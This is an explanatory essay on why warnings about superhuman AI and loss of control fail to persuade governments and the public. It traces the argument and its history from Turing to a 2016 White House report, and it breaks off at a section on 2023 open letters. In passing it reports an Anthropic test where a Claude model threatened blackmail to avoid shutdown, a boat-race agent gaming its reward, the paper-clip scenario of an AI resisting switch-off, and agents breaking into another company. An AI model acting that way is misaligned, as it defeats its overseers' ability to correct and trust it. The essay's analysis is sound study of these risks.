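# Why scientists struggle to explain superhuman AI risk to governments and the public

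## What has to be explained, and the proposed reasons why it fails to get across

Since the 1950s some scientists have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could become far more capable than people and escape human control. They have taken this warning to governments, legislatures and the general public, but there are complaints that these audiences do not understand it. Vocabulary is part of the difficulty, because speakers often treat several similar-sounding ideas as one.

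*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Singularity* is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. The mathematician I. J. Good described one route to it, the *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence. People in the industry now use the term *recursive self-improvement* for AI systems that build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn.

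Other terms describe the harms. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, and *extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. A Singularity could conceivably happen without loss of control, and people could conceivably lose control of a system well short of superintelligence. Not everyone uses words like "Singularity" as warnings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that the Singularity had already begun.

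The scientists who warn about superhuman AI are a mixed group and do not speak for their whole field. They include the late physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the theory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded a small research institute on the subject, has argued the case longer than most. Forecasters have joined them. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said in November 2026 that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to the Swedish news site Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* (2026).

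The claim under test is that scientists are warning governments about superhuman AI and that governments do not understand them. Policymakers tend to dismiss the danger "as overblown and speculative", according to *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank. But policymakers who dismiss the danger may still understand the warning. A minister may fail to follow the argument, follow it but disbelieve it, or believe it but still rank it below hospitals and fuel prices. These reactions look much the same to scientists.

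### The argument, one step at a time

The argument starts from the premise that AI may surpass people. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, so the premise does not require AI to feel anything, though the philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence presupposes sentience. Brookings cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Researchers who doubt that scaling will work could still expect another method to produce superintelligence.

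Newer systems have intensified the dispute. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the arrival of general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that outside testers objected that Astra scored 99.9% on a well-known set of puzzles with software OpenAI had helped tailor to the model, but 62.7% with the testers' neutral version.

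AI may also speed up its own development. If an AI does part of the research needed to build its successor, the successor arrives sooner and can do a larger part of the research that follows. Whether progress can continue this way without limit depends on how much further progress each gain makes possible. Suppose one unit of progress makes possible a further *r* units, which make possible *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is one half, total progress levels off at two units, but if *r* is one or more, progress continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

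Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. That claim is now out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though it adds that humans remain central to the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI itself could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to an estimate in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

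The pace can double even when *r* is below one, so a doubling does not establish an explosion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the figure.

The next step, and the one listeners most often lack, is that an AI system learns its goals instead of having them programmed in. Engineers reward behaviour that scores well in training, and the system acquires whatever tendencies earned the score. Brookings gives the example of an agent trained on a boat-racing computer game. Its developers wanted it to win races and rewarded it for points, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished.

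Brookings attributes such cases to badly specified tasks, and maintains that AI models are tools that do nothing unless people tell them to. The warning depends on a stronger claim, that unwanted tendencies persist in situations nobody planned for. Some evidence for this comes from an Anthropic test in which a Claude model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its task. It is not yet known how well such tests predict behaviour in ordinary use.

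Last, a more capable system with wrong goals may be hard to stop. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, and it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off. This requires neither malice nor a wish to live for its own sake. Bengio regards survival as a means to another goal as the most dangerous case. Critics doubt that trained systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, and no one has observed such a system resist a society determined to stop it.

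If a listener gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 24% chance of being true. Self-improvement would bring the danger sooner but isn't necessary to it, and without that step the figure is 34%. Either probability is low enough for someone to say honestly "I don't believe it" and high enough to justify precautions. So asking a politician whether he believes the warning is a poor way to find out whether he has understood it.

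### Long arguments and steep curves

The best-known explanation is that experts underestimate *inferential distance*, the number of reasoning steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to convey. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that people evolved in small bands where everyone shared the same background knowledge, so this distance hardly ever exceeded one step. Someone who had found a new oasis didn't have to explain what water was for. Yudkowsky thought modern specialists still expect short distances, so they go back one step when they need to go back two or more. The listener then hears a claim with no visible support and concludes that the speaker is crazy.

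This account fits the argument about AI risk well. Someone who says that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off has often skipped the examples that lead up to that claim, first the boat race and then the paper clips. Without those steps, the claim sounds like the plot of a film. Yudkowsky adds that speakers should not mention the distance between their knowledge and the audience's, because the audience will take it as condescension.

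His evidence, though, is a story about human evolution, not an experiment. The length of a chain of reasoning is also no reason to believe it, since each added step could be wrong. But the idea does predict that people who have had the steps explained to them will respond differently from people who have heard only the conclusion.

The evidence on exponential growth is better. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of yearly figures that multiplied by the same factor each year, and asked them for the value in the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, and ninety per cent of them gave less than half of that. Wagenaar and Timmers later described the error with a simple formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. When the true series grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step, people continue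 it as if the factor were roughly *e*^(*βb*), with *β* typically below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at each step, this means they typically expect it to rise by less than 15%. Extra data points did not improve the guesses. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that people erred considerably less when the series was inverted, so that the quantity shrank instead of growing.

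If a quantity starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months, someone who extends the first doubling in a straight line will expect another hour every four months.

| Months | Doubling every 4 months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

The straight-line guess is half the true value after one year and about a ninth of it after two. People's intuitive guesses may be even lower. Someone who expected growth of 15% per step from the second reading onwards would guess 2.6 hours after one year and 4 hours after two.

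METR's measurements of AI come close to this example. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI systems try the same tasks. For each system, they then work out the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet (first measured in April 2025) at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 (first measured in December 2025) at 320. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, so the exact values have since changed.

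Over the eight and a half months between the first and last of these measurements, doubling every four months would have led to 4.4 hours, and the straight line to 3.1. METR's estimate was 5.3 hours, but its interval, 2.8 to 12.2 hours, includes both. Showing a sceptical listener that the growth is exponential therefore requires the longer record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's later figures give a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, a little over four months.

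In 2026 AI systems became too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and for 26 of those METR had estimated the human time without measuring it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update with much longer tasks. Recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. Starting from one hour in April 2025, the straight-line projection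 would have reached about 6 hours by November, and doubling every four months would have reached about 29. A working week is well above the straight-line figure, though the comparison is rough because the old and new tasks differ.

Yet the chart also creates misunderstandings. A length of eight hours does not mean that the system works alone for eight hours, or that it can do any job a person does in a day. The update also included work that calls for judgment, and the systems did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. Poor intuition for growth also matters only while the growth lasts. Brookings makes the fair point that nothing in a finite world grows exponentially for ever, so a listener who expects the growth to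 slow has not necessarily misread the chart.

Intuition is also a poor guide to events without precedent. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, describes "first occurrence syndrome", in which officials discount what has never happened in their memory. Before Hurricane Katrina, for example, they discounted the risk of a flood on that scale in New Orleans. For AI, people draw on films instead, which are a poor substitute. Clarke and his co-author R. P. Eddy recall a 2011 radio interview in which an AI programmer said that the real danger was much worse than *The Terminator*. The interviewer could not think of anything worse than people hiding in ruins from killer machines, and the programmer explained that all the people would be dead.

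### No wreckage, and messengers with something to sell

For most of the period since the 1950s, people who warned about AI had no visible harm to point to, and their own argument implied that none might appear in time. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. If the lack of visible harm is why their warnings failed, a serious accident should persuade people where argument could not. This can now be tested against an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

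Yudkowsky himself expects accidents to do less to convince people. He and Nate Soares use the Titanic and Chernobyl to argue that when authorities insist a disaster cannot happen, people struggle to believe in it even after it has begun. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes the passage.

Listeners may also doubt the messenger's motives. Ethics Unwrapped notes that many leading figures in the industry called for a moratorium in 2023 and were soon racing ahead again. The dispute over METR's study raises similar doubts. Anthropic tells customers, investors and regulators that AI is speeding up AI research, but has blacked out much of the evidence. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), calls this irresponsible. Anthropic says the details could help rival developers. That may well be true, but a company with commercial secrets would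 say so in any case. If suspicion is the main obstacle, people should be more willing to listen to university scientists with no shares in the business than to company heads.

Disagreement among experts is a simpler obstacle. Clarke describes a decision-maker who hears a warning and asks, "Who else believes you?" On AI, many experts do and many do not. Politicians cannot settle a technical dispute between professors, so waiting for them to agree is a natural response, even for politicians who understand the warning. Waiting is less sensible than it looks, because experts who disagree about whether something is catastrophic have not agreed that it is safe.

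Fear of ridicule has the least evidence of the eight proposed reasons. Yudkowsky's essay explains why an audience would think the speaker mad, and Clarke and Eddy list a warning's outlandishness among the reasons people reject it. Mockery has come from AI researchers too. Andrew Ng reportedly compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. A politician or scientist may plausibly keep quiet to avoid such jokes, but showing this would require finding people who hid their private worries for that reason.

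Politicians also lack time and have other incentives. The typical decision-maker has a demanding job that leaves little time to look for more problems, Clarke writes in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. Responsibility for a new danger is often shared, so no one person has to act. The remedy may also be unwelcome, and Clarke gives the examples of taxes and regulation to limit climate change. With AI, the remedy might be to slow down a rich and growing industry.

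### When a warning is right, and when listeners are

Several of these reasons come from a wider study of ignored warnings. In their book *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy examined seven disasters that a qualified expert had predicted, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. They used the cases to build a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the warning, the decision-makers, the person who warns and the critics.

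Clarke and Eddy list several reasons why people ignore correct warnings, including the lack of any precedent, the size of the problem, a false consensus that all is well and how outlandish the claim sounds. Decision-makers may find the subject too complex, stick to an existing agenda, reject the remedy on ideological grounds, leave the matter to someone else or settle for a half-measure. The person giving the warning may have an off-putting manner. Critics may have careers invested in the accepted view, refuse to listen to outsiders or say that now is not the time. Clarke and Eddy then discussed future dangers, including AI, and asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra, but left the question open.

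The AI warning has many of the features on that list, but this is weaker evidence that the warning is correct than it seems, because Clarke and Eddy drew their main cases from warnings that came true. False alarms can also describe unprecedented, enormous and outlandish threats, and can also come from awkward people. Without a comparable set of false alarms, nobody can say how much more often the listed features accompany true warnings.

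That leaves room for the sceptics' explanation, that the case is weak and listeners are right to discount it. Brookings takes a moderate version of this view, that the danger deserves research but more urgent harms should come first. Some of its supporting evidence is now out of date, as its verdict on AI research shows. More recently, Naam compared METR's chart with records of real work inside AI companies. He found that systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's headline finding from its internal data was that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. Much of the gap between 16 minutes and several hours comes from the success rate required, so listeners who hear only one of the figures get very different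 impressions of how near the danger is, depending on which one they hear.

The sceptics' explanation makes a different prediction from the other seven. If the sceptics are right, people who can restate the argument correctly will be no more alarmed than people who cannot, and better explanations will change few minds. If the problem is inferential distance or a poor feel for growth, a patient explanation should make an audience more worried.

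## Warnings from 1951 to 2016

Between 1951 and 2016, the people who warned about superhuman AI had no capable system to show anyone. The computers of 1951 calculated the orbits of minor planets. The most famous AI of 2016 beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Audiences had only the argument to judge, which makes it easier to see who understood it and what they concluded from it.

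### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper set out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave two radio talks in about 1951 in which he imagined machines overtaking people. In one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), given on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers". He went on, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments about the danger).

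Turing discussed the idea in a single sentence, which ended with a reference to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. In it, a professor persuades his country that machines will supplant people, and the citizens destroy most of their machinery. Turing did not propose destroying machines. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

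The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, is better documented. Turing gave it on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow station. According to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004), a typical broadcast there had about 90,000 listeners, while popular programmes on other stations had a few million. An unusually large share of the Third Programme's listeners were academics and artists.

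Turing said that a thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people, and asked, "then where should we be?" He thought the human species would feel greatly humbled even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by switching off the machines' power when it mattered. He said pigs or rats could in theory supersede people too, but nobody worries about that because they have hardly become more intelligent. He considered the new danger much closer, and said it would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

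Turing's warning was an odd one. He raised the danger while discussing the irrational reasons why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, and the harm he dwelt on was humiliation. He then recommended trying to build such a machine to find out how people think. A listener could have understood him correctly and felt no alarm.

Jones traced one review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly, *The Listener*. Armstrong wanted to put up his hand every few minutes, like a schoolboy, to ask what Turing meant. He wrote that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it seemed to him a misuse of words, not because it frightened him. Turing's mother remembered a warmer reception in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her life of her son, where she recalled general agreement that he had put his case very clearly. She was hardly a neutral witness, and Armstrong,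 the one professional listener on record, objected to the word "think" without getting as far as what a cleverer machine might do.

Other scientists were meanwhile telling the same audience not to overrate computers. Newspapers were calling them "electronic brains", and the experts used their airtime to correct this. Ten days before Turing spoke, the mathematician Douglas Hartree said that a computer carried out its instructions "literally and blindly". In 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay had explained binary numbers and computer storage to try to show that computers were not brains. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, doubts that this proved anything, because nobody could say if an equally detailed account of the brain would have settled whether people think.

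### Wiener and the man who wrote the checkers program

By 1960, Norbert Wiener thought the American public had learned this lesson too well. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes turning after the war from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new technology.

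In December 1959 Wiener lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* printed the lecture the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that the public had an "imperfect understanding" of modern machines. He said the man in the street assumed that a machine could produce only what people had put into it, and concluded that people could always step in and change its course. Turing had said that the man in the street took computers for brains, and that most scientists were contemptuous of him for it. By Wiener's account, the man in the street now shared the scientists' view.

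Wiener's counter-example was an IBM program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and uses them in later games. After ten to twenty hours of this, the IBM program could beat the man who wrote it.

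Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. Turing's idea of turning off the power does not help unless someone knows when to do it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, he may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

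This is most of the modern argument, including the step about goals that listeners most often miss. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the program had beaten, quickly answered it. *Science* printed his refutation in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes its best-known lines. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

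Samuel had ample technical background, but these lines rebut the idea that machines have a will, and Wiener's best example does not depend on that idea. The bottle factory in that example has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Turing had said in 1951 that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but that people need not know what the consequences of their orders will be. Samuel defended only the first point. Wiener had invited the misreading, because he had compared clever machines to a Greek slave who dominates his duller Roman master, and had illustrated the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie of the *Arabian Nights*.

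Samuel's view also reached businessmen. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's guess that the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the human brain was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Burck noted that columnists worried about unemployment. He also discussed an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared among other things that military computers would react too fast for people to exercise judgment. He objected that their warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", though he admitted that only fools would ignore them. He added that because the warnings had been made, people were unlikely to overlook them. Clarke and Eddy's seven disasters are a good reason to doubt that inference.

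Samuel kept his opinion for the rest of his career. In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "an almost paranoid obsession" and thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see how much good computers did. Two decades of useful computers were some evidence for Samuel's view, but Wiener had feared computers that learned from experience, and few of these did.

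### Good's proviso and Vinge's forecast

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote for specialists in computing and favoured superhuman machines. Good (1966) set out his idea of the intelligence explosion in a paper usually dated 1965. He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

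Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. Gizmodo observes that writers on the Singularity rarely leave out his passage about the explosion, but they usually omit his opening sentence. Some also omit the proviso, and the quotation in Gizmodo's own article ends just before it. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good wrote in a 1998 biographical note, which hardly anyone saw, that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

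Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, presented the idea to engineers in March 1993, at a symposium in Ohio sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (available in copies such as The Decoder's), he quotes Good and objects that Good did not pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

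Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He did not ask NASA to do anything. NASA printed the paper in the proceedings, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* brought it to a wider public.

Wiener was the only one of these four writers who urged caution, and he was addressing scientists. Turing recommended trying to build thinking machines, Good wanted the effort to succeed soon, and Vinge thought nobody could prevent it. Nobody had yet brought a warning to governments, so they could hardly have failed to understand one.

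### How "Singularity" became an awkward word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving usable answers. Vinge meant that forecasts of the human future would similarly break down. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the word a more cheerful meaning in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted it would come in 2045 and looked forward to people merging with their machines and living as long as they liked.

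This sounded like religion to many people. In a 1998 novel, the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod had already described the Singularity as the Rapture for nerds, after the moment when some Christians expect God to lift believers to heaven. The two ideas are alike in that both involve a promised transformation and an escape from death. This likeness has no bearing on whether a machine might pursue the wrong goal, but someone who had learned the word from Kurzweil could easily mistake a warning about the Singularity for a statement of faith.

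Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI, but he came to think the danger was more important. The institute's name made its staff's work harder. In one summary of its case, the institute offered rational analysis and "not storytelling", and attributed the idea of a robot rebellion to science fiction. It thought the more plausible danger was an AI indifferent to humans.

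In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, took over the institute's annual conference. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the name it still had when its leaders published a bestselling book in 2025. Its stated reason for the change was that people confused the two organisations, so the change should not be read as an admission that the word "singularity" had failed. Nick Bostrom openly gave up the word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), because people used it in too many senses and it had picked up an almost millenarian air.

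### The AAAI panel

AI researchers made the first organised response. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. About two dozen researchers took part, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Margaret Boden, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was a member. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975.

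The chairs published an interim report that August. Members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone tried to judge how likely it was.

They also worried that ordinary people, futurists and science-fiction writers focused on extreme outcomes and overlooked the nearer benefits and problems of AI. They suggested that researchers should tell people how unlikely the extreme outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The field's leading professional body therefore also believed that the public misunderstood AI, but thought that a better understanding would make people calmer. *The New York Times* covered the meeting in July 2009 under the headline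 "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

The panel is the best evidence from these years that informed people could hear the argument and discount it. The evidence would be stronger if the members had explained their reasoning, but their interim report was a few pages long and mostly stated their opinions, so outsiders could accept its conclusions only on trust.

### Johnny Depp, the Terminator and Mars

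Scientists first took the warning to a mass audience in 2014. In the film *Transcendence*, released that April, Johnny Depp plays a researcher whose mind survives inside a computer. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the film as the starting point for an article in *The Independent* on 1 May. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They said its short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could control it at all. They also asked whether people would simply reply that they would leave the lights on if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades.

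The alien comparison is a good explanation because it quickly shows that even a distant arrival can call for preparation. The authors also said that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. That was an awkward point to make in an article about a science-fiction film, and they even used Depp's character to explain the Singularity. Three of the four authors were physicists and the other was a leading AI researcher, but *The Independent* named only Hawking in its headline, so a casual reader would not have learned that an AI researcher was involved.

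Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer. The book included the steps of the argument that a newspaper article has to skip, such as the reasoning behind the paper-clip example. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. The book sold well for a work of academic philosophy, but many more people saw the tweet in which Elon Musk recommended it and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

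In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a small organisation that Tegmark had helped found, tried a milder approach. After a conference in Puerto Rico, it published a short open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, though an accompanying research agenda discussed the control of advanced systems and the AAAI panel's doubts. The letter's wording attracted people who would not have signed a prediction of catastrophe, including Horvitz, Selman and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Thousands of others eventually signed.

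Some of the press turned it back into a prophecy of doom. The technology site CNET reported that AI experts had signed a letter to protect mankind from machines. Articles on the subject so often came with a picture of the Terminator, or some other armed robot, that the Future of Life Institute later published a page to correct the impression, joking that such articles were useful because they summed up exactly the scenario that AI researchers did not worry about. The picture suggests that a dangerous AI would hate people and have a robot body. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on either, so readers could reject the picture without having considered his argument.

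In March 2015, Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He made his joke about Mars that month to explain why he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil. He accepted that killer robots might exist in the far future. Like Samuel in 1960, he was dismissing the danger of a machine with bad intentions. His point about timing deserves a separate answer, because work can be premature if nobody yet knows what form the problem will take.

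In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without any thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His comparison holds only if someone was in fact planning the journey, and in 2015 someone was. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and DeepMind's founders said openly that they aimed to build general intelligence. This undermines the comparison with an empty planet that nobody was trying to reach, though it does not show that useful safety work was possible so early.

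### The White House replies

The first considered answer from a government came on 12 October 2016, when a committee of President Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials had held public workshops in late spring and summer and collected 161 written responses. Most of the report covers subjects such as jobs, fairness, self-driving cars and weapons, but it also discusses superintelligence.

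The committee's report competently described the argument, from recursive self-improvement to a dystopian scenario in which people would at best lose control of their destiny and at worst die out. The committee concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee gave two main reasons. It agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and it thought the government should follow almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term ones. It also wanted officials to monitor progress, and asked companies to tell the government if important milestones looked close.

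The claim about timing reflected what many specialists were saying. In September 2016 Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel, published a survey asking 80 of the association's fellows when they expected superintelligence. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% thought it would take longer than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked about dates, not danger, and that people can worry now about something they expect in thirty years. Their correction is sound, but it does not dispute the claim about timing, on which the White House relied.

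Its claim about policy is weaker. Safety research is worth paying for whether the danger is near or far. But if the fears were justified, a government might also want limits on development or a treaty with rivals. Both take years to prepare and are hard to justify by privacy problems alone. The policies for justified and unjustified fears coincide only while the danger is distant. Since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the committee's estimate of "at least decades" has looked much less reliable.

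Obama discussed the subject that autumn in *Wired* with Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab. He said that his science advisers thought general AI was still fairly far off, and that he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world. He said they should worry instead about hostile people breaking into computer systems. He also gave an example similar to Wiener's, of a self-teaching program whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. When Ito said that people could watch for the breakthroughs that general AI would need, Obama joked that somebody should stand near the power cord and pull it out at the right moment. Turing had suggested the same remedy in 1951, and Wiener had explained in 1960 why people might not know when to use it.

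### Which explanations fit these years

The sceptics' explanation fits the best-informed listeners. Samuel, the AAAI panel and the White House committee had the knowledge and time to follow the argument, but all set it aside. The committee's staff spent months on the subject, so the explanation that politicians are too busy to listen does not apply to them. As the sceptics would predict, officials who could restate the case were no more alarmed than people who could not.

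However, the restatements all omit the possibility that a machine could do harm because someone gave it slightly the wrong goal. Samuel said that a machine has no will, Ng spoke of AI turning evil, and the committee's summary went straight from great intelligence to lost control. Inferential distance may therefore have mattered at this one step in the argument, even among experts, though nobody tested whether explaining it would have changed their minds.

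Forecasters of the period tended to expect too much, so a poor feel for exponential growth explains little here. As Burck recounts, Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty for a computer to beat the champion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. People who remembered these forecasts had a decent reason to discount later ones.

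Burck's complaint about "supposition and extrapolation" is the clearest evidence that the lack of visible harm put people off. Experts also disagreed throughout the period. There is little sign that people suspected the motives of those giving warnings. Wiener had nothing to sell, whereas Samuel worked for a company that made computers. The jokes about Mars and the Rapture are on record, but evidence that such ridicule kept anyone quiet is harder to find.

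It also matters that the warning was modest, which none of the eight explanations takes into account. The signatories of 2015 asked for more research on making AI safe, and the White House recommended it in 2016, so by that measure officials had understood the scientists well enough.

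## The two public letters of 2023

In 2015 the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI asked for more research. In March 2023 the institute used a new open letter to ask AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with no argument or policy proposal. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark signed both 2023 letters. Both organisations were trying to answer the question that Richard Clarke's decision-maker asks, "Who else believes you?" The 2023 letters allow a rough comparison of two ways to word the same warning, though events between March and May also changed the audience.

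By the time the letters appeared, people no longer had to imagine a capable machine, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

### A six-month pause

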